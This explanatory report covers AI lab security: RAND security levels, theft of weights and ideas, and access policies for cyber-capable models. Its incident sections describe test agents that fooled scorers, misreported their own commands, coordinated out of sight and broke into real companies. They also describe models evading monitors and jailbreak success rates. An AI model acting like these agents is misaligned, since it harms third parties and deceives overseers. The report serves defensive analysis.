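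If the experts had given OC3 a 2 instead of a 1, the vetting would belong at SL3. A developer aiming for SL3 would then have to investigate its backers and might have to refuse money from some of them. Raising the experts' estimate from 19% to 21% could be enough to change the score, and nobody could confirm that difference by observation.

The rule also lets the developer leave open a route with a 19% chance of success. At those odds, five independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. A developer that expects many attempts should therefore look at routes that score 1 as well, especially if blocking them is cheap.

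RAND combined the rule with judgements about how measures work together and how much backup they need, and it revised the lists after repeated consultation. Extortion scores 4 for OC3, so the rule would put protection against it at SL3. RAND does put background checks and insider-threat programmes there, but it leaves bodyguards for executives and staff with sensitive access until SL5. Protection against side-channel attacks, which score 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, is split between SL4 and SL5. SL4 includes simple precautions, such as keeping untrusted devices out of the room, while SL5 adds random noise and delays to hide the signals a machine leaks. The OC4 score was among those the experts disagreed on most, and if it had been 1, the rule would have put even the simple precautions at SL5.

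The experts largely agreed on which measures belong at SL1 and SL2, and differed over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about whether the measures would work at all. Some said the number of employees with access to the weights had to be in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. RAND's SL3 list allows up to 20 people to make copies, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them through a channel with limited output.

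### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

One critic, Brianna Rosen, spoke on the record. Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). Her statement supports the unnamed sources' account, though she may have relied on some of the same assessments.

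The rating is hard to interpret because the press accounts don't list the missing measures. "Just below SL3" could describe a company that has not finished its paperwork, or one whose researchers can still copy the weights. RAND did not intend its lists as a formal standard, so two assessors could reasonably rate the same company differently. As newmoney's Greek account of the *Financial Times* story points out, the rating is a judgement about resilience and doesn't mean that anyone has stolen a model. The levels also don't cover every kind of intrusion, so a developer could reach SL3 and still suffer something like the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview.

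Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal. It said it was investing in stronger safeguards and that no leading developer had reached the level required. The admission about its own security is good evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' networks, so its claim about them is weaker evidence.

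Anthropic's earlier commitments are consistent with a rating just below SL3. Its ASL-3 standard of May 2025 did not cover defence against sophisticated insiders, but RAND's OC3 includes insiders such as a senior member of the research team. If Anthropic would call such a person a sophisticated insider, a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

OpenAI has published less that outsiders can check. It told the Financial Times that protecting its models was a priority and that it used several layers of defence, including AI, according to Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*. In Politis' account, OpenAI didn't say what type of attacker the defences should stop. Babel's *FT*, a 2025 Ukrainian summary of an earlier Financial Times story, reports that OpenAI kept much of its technology on systems disconnected from the internet, used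 fingerprint scanners on some doors, and blocked all internet connections that staff had not specifically approved. These resemble measures on RAND's lists, but an outsider can't tell from them which level the company had reached.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of both RAND reports, criticised the developers' plans as well as their current security. He noted that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety policy called for only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not designed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. He also found no concrete security commitments in version 2 of OpenAI's policy, even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. The companies may have changed these plans since then.

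### When weaker attackers gain stronger tools

A developer that chooses SL3 assumes that syndicates and insiders will remain about as capable as RAND's experts thought they were in 2024. RAND ranks attackers partly by how many people they have, but AI can now do much of those people's work. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), people did as little as 10% to 20% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code. At that ratio, a ten-person OC3 group could do the work of 50 to 100 people, and RAND puts an OC4 group at 100 people.

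The calculation exaggerates what a gang would gain, because OC4 attackers also have a state's help and human agents they can place inside a company. Eight of RAND's 38 routes score 1 for OC3 but higher for OC4, and several of them depend on such advantages, including getting an agent hired, evading physical access controls, armed break-ins and organisational leverage. An AI agent that writes exploits does little to help a gang with these.

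AI probably matters more for routes that OC3 attackers can already use. A large supply of zero-days scores 2 for OC3, meaning a 20% to 40% chance of success, and 4 for OC4, meaning 60% to 80%. If AI raised the OC3 score to 4, a syndicate would be much more likely to succeed, but a developer that relied only on RAND's rule would keep the same defences, because the old score was already above 1.

Suppose an OC3 attacker, such as a syndicate, has a 20% chance of getting through each independent layer of defence. It would get through both layers at SL3 4% of the time. If AI doubled its chance per layer to 40%, it would get through both 16% of the time. A third layer would reduce that to 6.4%, and a fourth to 2.6%. The developer would need four layers, the number RAND recommends at SL4, to be at least as safe from this attacker as before. Even four may not be enough if one flaw can defeat several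 layers at once.

A developer can respond by adopting only part of SL4. RAND encourages companies to adjust its lists of defences when the attackers they expect don't fit its ranks. If AI mainly improves hacking, the developer could add SL4's stronger software defences first and leave investor vetting until it has to withstand attacks by states.

A developer would also have to plan for attackers who are still improving. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of hacking task AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continued, it would grow about 34-fold in two years. Defences that are designed to stop today's syndicates but take two years to build could be too weak by the time they are finished.

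### The argument over SL5

Nevo proposes a national programme to make SL5 possible in the United States. His main argument is that the work will take years, so the country couldn't keep AI systems from hostile states in time if national security suddenly came to depend on it. He wants government and industry to develop the necessary tools now, even if they don't use all of them immediately.

RAND's 2024 report supports his claim about timing. It concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A developer can store spare copies of the weights on an isolated network, but it earns money by letting customers use the model online. To protect the copies in use, RAND suggested a sealed hardware device that runs the model and can't output its weights, but it knew of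 no existing version. A related technique, confidential computing, decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of a chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it for SL4, but it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

Nevo recommends starting with small facilities that can run models but not train them, then building full-scale data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories. He also proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords. Commercial testers can't fully imitate such attacks.

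He doubts that companies would pay for enough security on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if a hostile state steals or sabotages its model, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, partly agrees. She told the Financial Times that the companies "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to".

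The encryption warnings of December 2026 strengthen the argument for strong security. Daily Sabah reports that the NSA called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other US officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. An intelligence service would want a model that can help break encryption, and might make stealing it one of its few top-priority operations. That would raise the threat from OC4 to OC5 even if the service's abilities stayed the same.

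The most immediate objection to strong security is that it slows research. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports Rosen's view that better protection would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could delay model development. Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, the experts RAND interviewed most disputed those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

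Whether stronger security is worth the delay it causes depends partly on how likely theft is. Suppose a developer has a 12-month lead over a rival state, and theft would erase it. If stronger security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 40% to 10%, it saves 3.6 months of the lead on average. A developer that cared only about its lead should accept a delay of up to 3.6 months in that year. If the chance of theft started at only 10%, even perfect security would justify a delay of no more than 1.2 months. These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm a thief could do with the model, which is the main concern of many who support SL5.

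Another objection is that SL5 might not work. Some of RAND's experts said that no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Others thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker. Either view suggests that SL5 would be a waste of money. SL5 makes sense only if a company can sometimes stop the most capable states, but not with its current measures. The public evidence can't settle whether that is true, because successful state operations often stay secret.

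Few people in this debate expect a company to defend itself alone. RAND thought SL5 would probably require help from the national security community, and Rosen wants companies to receive classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. But government help doesn't suit every threat model. RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state acting in secret, and warned that developers would find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

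Nevo answers the concern about delay by arguing that building the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow research, and that the country can decide later whether it needs them. This is a good argument for starting the slowest work early. RAND similarly advises developers who may need a higher level within a few years to begin that level's slowest measures while they complete the lower levels. The argument is weaker as a reason to wait before using the tools, because moving a model to an SL5 facility won't recover a copy that a state took while the developer was at SL3.

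### Ideas that leak in conversation

Developers have to guard their techniques and know-how as well as their models' weights, because a rival could steal these even if the weights were perfectly protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, and their July 2026 report for RAND describes 44 ways to steal them. The weights are a large file that a company can lock up, but an insight may exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' memories. A thief may need only a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen to steal one.

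Defences that protect a model's weights can fail to protect the ideas behind it, because ideas take up far less data. One of RAND's SL3 options limits each researcher's output to roughly 100 bits per second. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take more than 2,000 years, but copying a page of text, at about 3,000 bytes, would take four minutes. RAND's 2024 study had focused on weights partly because an engineer could carry a model's design out of the building in their head.

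Stealing these ideas could save a developer a lot of computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power if it acquired all the improvements it had missed. A real theft would usually save less, because the thief would miss some improvements and might already have read about or discovered others.

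A criminal gang that steals a model's weights can use the model as it is, but insights about how to train models are of little use to a gang without a data centre. A state with its own AI industry could use both. The stolen model would give it an immediate gain that shrinks as newer models appear, and the insights would help it build newer models of its own. A developer that guards only its weights may therefore prevent criminals from misusing its model while doing much less to stop a rival state from catching up.

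Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five ranks of attacker. These levels add to the protection of weights rather than replace it, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

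The main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separate network areas and programmes to detect insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 could require shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to disrupt daily work more than equivalent protection for weights, because researchers use ideas all day but seldom need to handle the full set of weights.

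According to Babel, OpenAI began limiting access to sensitive information in 2024 through a policy called "information tenting". Staff who worked on its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in a shared office. The policy greatly reduced the number of people who knew about new algorithms, but it also prevented researchers outside the tent from pointing out mistakes or suggesting better methods.

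## What happens when a threat model leaves an attacker out?

A developer that limits what its own researchers can learn treats trusted people as a possible source of harm. Three sets of incidents in 2026 showed how unevenly developers had applied that idea. In April, a contractor's employee helped outsiders use a restricted model. Later, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI systems had broken into other companies while being tested for hacking ability. The developers had seldom stated the assumptions that failed, so we mostly have to infer them from the precautions the developers took.

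### The contractor who was already inside

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, as The Next Web reports, withheld it from general release because it could attack computer systems. Selected organisations could use it for defence under Project Glasswing. According to a bulletin by Cal-CSIC (2026), California's cyber security centre, the project managed the risk of misuse by restricting the model to "secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls". Anthropic was protecting the use of the model as well as its weights, and the plan relied on the people working in those environments.

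A small group from a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic and the group also used information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration supported it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the intrusion went beyond the vendor's environment. It later said it had revoked the access.

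The group used a copy of the model that Anthropic was running, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access. It could not have cut off someone who had stolen the weights. But it is unclear how long the group would have kept its access if nobody had told a journalist.

Most lists of attackers, including RAND's, cover insiders, but these insiders worked for other companies, which did their own hiring and supervision. Suppose 40 partner organisations each give 100 people access, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing that access in a given month. If those chances are independent, someone will share it in about 33% of months. Halving the number of people still leaves 18%, so a developer also has to watch how people use the model. In August, Anthropic said it was preparing rules for partners with access to the later Mythos 5, but it presented them as a response to its test incidents,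 not to the April access.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its network. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion and that it had told the police, but did not know who was responsible. It suggested that the attacker had used either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers.

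The agents had been taking ExploitGym, the test that requires full exploits. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards its customers get, to measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolation to protect everyone else. According to OpenAI's technical report, the controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled connections to the outside, among other things, and were based on the company's "understanding of the threat at the time". Most of the agents were also supposed to have no contact with one another.

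Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

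Many of these agents had impossible tasks and tried to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of the agents active on the board at that stage joined in anyway, though the records show some agents refusing elsewhere. Those that joined gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

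OpenAI withdrew the test and locked away the weights of the research model that had led the attack. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hugging Face fixed the flaws and replaced the affected credentials. Much of the attack had happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face also arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

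### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three real organisations. The company Irregular had supplied the test environments, in which Claude models attacked fictional targets. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

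Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of those systems, which belonged to a security company, to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

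In August, Anthropic found a set of runs that its search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible, tried eight times to quit, and attacked an outside system after it found no way to stop. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

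Until July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the runs had finished. If it had checked a random tenth of them, it would have had a 10% chance of seeing any given run, and a 34% chance of seeing at least one of the four in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Sampling can show how common a behaviour is, but it is a poor way to catch one that occurs in six of 141,006 runs.

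Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July and resumed them after adding a program that blocks a model's attempts to leave its test environment and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets out new practices for outside testers. Testers should check before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated, tell the model which targets are off limits, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor the runs as they happen.

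### The AI agent as a threat actor

OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests without protections that they put on the models their customers use. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its three July cases.

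The system under test could attack people, but both companies treated it mainly as an object to measure. They may have thought it safe to remove these safeguards because a test has no malicious customer. Anthropic concedes that a test containing only fictional companies "may appear to be low-risk". It appears that way when people consider only what is inside the test and overlook what a model might reach from it.

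NIST's three factors (capability, intent and targeting) explain why an agent is easy to leave off a list of attackers. The developers knew the models were capable, and each agent started inside a company's systems, much as an employee does. But the agents had no grudge, employer or chosen victim. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents were trying to pass a test, so an assessor looking only for hostile intent would have rated them harmless.

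A more useful question would have been what an agent does when it can't finish its task honestly. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet tasks from that group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Investigators also have to consider that an agent's records of its actions, and its explanations for them, may be false. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misreported some of the agent's commands, on a small scale, because agents were experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer. In July, Anthropic largely accepted its models' explanation that they had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values.

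In September, Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims. It had replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself continued the attack in most of its replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

### Wrong threat models or neglected precautions?

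Joshua Saxe, formerly of Meta, told ChinaTalk that the industry could have predicted these escapes and had not taken basic measures against them, such as better isolation and having people watch the models. He blamed the pressure to release quickly, which he thinks has left AI companies with the security culture of a graduate students' computer lab. By his account, Meta, Irregular and AISI had also had similar incidents in the past year or so. He acknowledged that he couldn't speak directly to what had happened inside the companies.

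OpenAI's timeline gives him a good deal of support. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff on call traced a security tool's alarm to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI was already monitoring its models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests.

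The evidence from Anthropic supports Saxe even more strongly. Its models used an open connection and simple methods, and the company believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" and that a company-wide security drive in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This suggests that testers can avoid such incidents, although Anthropic's initial scan missed an incident.

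Before the July breach, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* had warned that a model used inside a company could become "an insider threat". The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating systems that run code and monitoring the credentials that programs use.

OpenAI had isolated its agents and tested the isolation, but they got out by combining previously unknown flaws and sharing discoveries between runs that were supposed to be separate. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. A designer who considers them one at a time will think the isolation is excellent. But if their chances are independent and any agent that succeeds tells the rest, there is a 70% chance that they all learn a way out. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated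 attack needs continuous human direction, or that human limits on attention and coordination will slow it down.

Isolation also doesn't help when a test requires the internet. AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

It is unclear how much monitoring would have helped. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, so this estimate is probably too optimistic. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the 27 June alert did not stop the run. When Anthropic tried a new kind of monitor on its own incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

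The decision of 27 June suggests that both readings are partly right. If a human intruder had been moving through OpenAI's research network, the staff on call would almost certainly have shut them out. They had much of the relevant evidence but seem to have mistaken an attacker for a test behaving oddly. Specialists had foreseen the danger, as Saxe says, but their warnings had not changed the on-call staff's assumptions. OpenAI has not fully explained the decision, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company handled the incident.

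Most of what went wrong in Anthropic's tests was due to neglected precautions. In the Hugging Face incident, neglected precautions help explain why the agents had weeks to practise, but OpenAI's isolation failed largely because the company had underestimated what the agents could do together. This judgement is based on public incidents, which may not be typical. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story, says that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it.

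Saxe limited his claim to the AI of mid-2026 or a few months earlier. He expects precautions that would have been enough then to be inadequate within a year. Training runs are growing, and developers want the tasks in them to resemble real work, which means giving models more access. A developer that learns only to check its internet connections will be prepared for the incidents of 2026 but could underestimate the next generation of agents.

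## Who should get access to a model that can attack?

A developer that can contain its own agents still has to decide which outsiders may use them. A model that finds flaws for a hospital's security team can find the same flaws for an extortionist, and the developer often can't tell the two customers apart. Several developers have therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their safety policies call for stronger safeguards or limits on release. Each threshold depends on a guess about who would misuse the model and what they would gain.

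### Where three developers draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model is "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

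The Frontier Model Forum listed the other two developers' thresholds in February 2026. Anthropic's was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Google DeepMind's is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

| Threshold | Assumed attacker | Target | Harm | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
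| OpenAI, High | Existing attackers, who could now do more | Reasonably hardened targets, or software with useful flaws | Many more attacks of familiar kinds | Safeguards against misuse before release; tighter security during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | Someone acting alone | Many hardened critical systems | Catastrophe, such as the hacking of military or industrial systems | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
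| Anthropic, early 2026 | Not named | Not named | Destructive attacks and intrusions that are hard to detect | No risk level attached |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Not named | Not named | Extra harm "at severe scale" | Further safeguards, which the threshold leaves open |

OpenAI is the most specific of the three, but it sets a high threshold. It calls harm severe only if the harm kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The NotPetya worm, which caused roughly $10 billion in damage, would fall well below that threshold, although OpenAI says its safeguards also cover lesser harms.

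When a developer's policy is vague about attackers, readers have to guess which ones it means. Google DeepMind's threshold, for example, mentions neither low-skilled nor highly skilled attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) grouped it with thresholds about highly skilled attackers. A month later, the Frontier Model Forum concluded that most developers' policies concern low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss well-resourced ones.

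A developer's formal risk threshold doesn't determine who gets access to a model. According to one commentator, Anthropic's rewritten policy has no formal rating for offensive cyber capabilities. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra crossed the company's highest formal threshold, but OpenAI released it widely with its attacking abilities blocked.

### A line or a probability?

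Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made five criticisms of the industry's thresholds. They think developers concentrate on novel, spectacular attacks and may miss gradual changes in common ones. They object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which a company can reinterpret as its models improve. Many policies compare a new model with models already available, so each small step can look acceptable while the total risk grows. Companies often don't make clear whether they are rating the model alone or the model in an expert's hands. The policies also treat risk as yes-or-no, while risk managers in other fields use probabilities.

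Later results have weakened the criticism about novelty the most. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues gave the automated takeover of a fully patched company network as an example of a low-probability event. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardened range, though a configuration error gave them a head start.

The complaint about vague words is stronger. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what "significant" means, and a few companies have shown that more exact wording is possible. Magic, an AI developer, specifies a tenfold fall in a malicious expert's costs for discovering new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta specifies flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. An early OpenAI draft used a doubling of attackers' productivity as its measure, but OpenAI dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues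 don't know why.

Their remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on those that feed into it. An analyst can combine test results, incident data and expert opinion in one network, and update all of it when any part changes. SaferAI's models of cyber risk use a similar idea.

In an invented example, tests suggest a 70% chance that a model can write exploits for hardened software, and there is a 20% chance that criminals can get past its safeguards. If both are true, the chance of a major incident within a year is 50%. Otherwise it is 5%. If the model's ability and the criminals' success are independent, the overall chance is about 11%. If further tests prove that the model has the ability, the chance of an incident rises only to 14%. If testers then find a weakness in the safeguards that raises the criminals' chance of getting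 past them to 90%, the chance of an incident rises to about 46%. A developer that relied only on a capability threshold would have reacted to the proof of ability and ignored the weakness in the safeguards.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing and don't propose a specific limit. Someone would still have to choose the probability at which to restrict a model, so the decision would again depend on a yes-or-no threshold. The method also needs estimates of how many attackers adopt AI and how much damage they do, the quantities experts agree on least. For now, the method may be most useful for identifying which unknown matters most.

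### How OpenAI judged Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' best score on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

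OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because the model could have seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that to run its own code.

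OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two zero-days during the test. Specialists also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary account administrator powers.

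This is strong evidence that Astra can develop zero-day exploits for some hardened software, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, because OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system. Irregular, which also tested the model, found that it failed against "fully hardened targets". AISI's later result on Zero Energy, where Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, gives more support to the other half of OpenAI's definition, which concerns whole attacks. But in September, before that result, the rating was a judgement that leaned towards caution.

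OpenAI had mixed incentives. It said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026), the company considers sales to defenders a critical source of revenue, and those customers may see a Critical rating as a sign of a powerful product.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The framework does not require anyone outside OpenAI to agree to the decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time.

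The general version of Astra reviews code and repairs flaws but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The full version went first to a small group of testers that included the US government. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. A related programme, Daybreak Red, covers authorised attacks, such as those by testers a company hires to break into its own network.

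On 5 November, OpenAI gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rates Critical. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

This division works only if the general version's safeguards hold. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests written to get around its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. But the 91.5% rate covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs separate programs that screen for abuse and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, so repeated attempts should become harder. One forbidden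 answer may also fall far short of a working attack.

Restricting customers doesn't help if the model itself acts without permission. In a test OpenAI built from the hardest tasks in the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that finding no failures in its tests doesn't prove Astra is reliable elsewhere. It therefore monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers let it use tools, though Astra can sometimes evade such monitoring when testers tell it to.

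### Four ways to release a model

| Option | Who can use it to attack | What the developer must believe about attackers |
|---|---|---|
| General release with blocking | Anyone who defeats the safeguards | Few can defeat them, and those who do will be noticed in time |
| Verified users | People whom the developer has approved for security work | They can't easily pose as defenders or take over defenders' accounts |
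| Closed group | A limited number of chosen organisations | They have no comparable tool, and no way in through a partner |
| Open weights | Anyone | They gain little from the model, or less than defenders do |

General release is easier to justify if the developer can undo it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes cyber misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably be discovered first and the developer can then withdraw the model. But an attacker could start with a large attack. Withdrawing the model would not stop a worm that someone had already released, and attackers who split their work among several companies' models may never be discovered.

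When a developer limits access to verified users, its task shifts from blocking requests to checking people. OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, describes a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Users who want a more permissive model have to accept more conditions, such as identity checks, legal declarations, minimum security standards and monitoring.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers. If the developer catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else, it lets in 10 attackers and turns away 495 honest applicants. Stricter checks would let in fewer attackers but probably turn away more honest applicants. Letting in 10 attackers might be tolerable if the developer watches accounts closely, but not if one of them sells access to hundreds of others.

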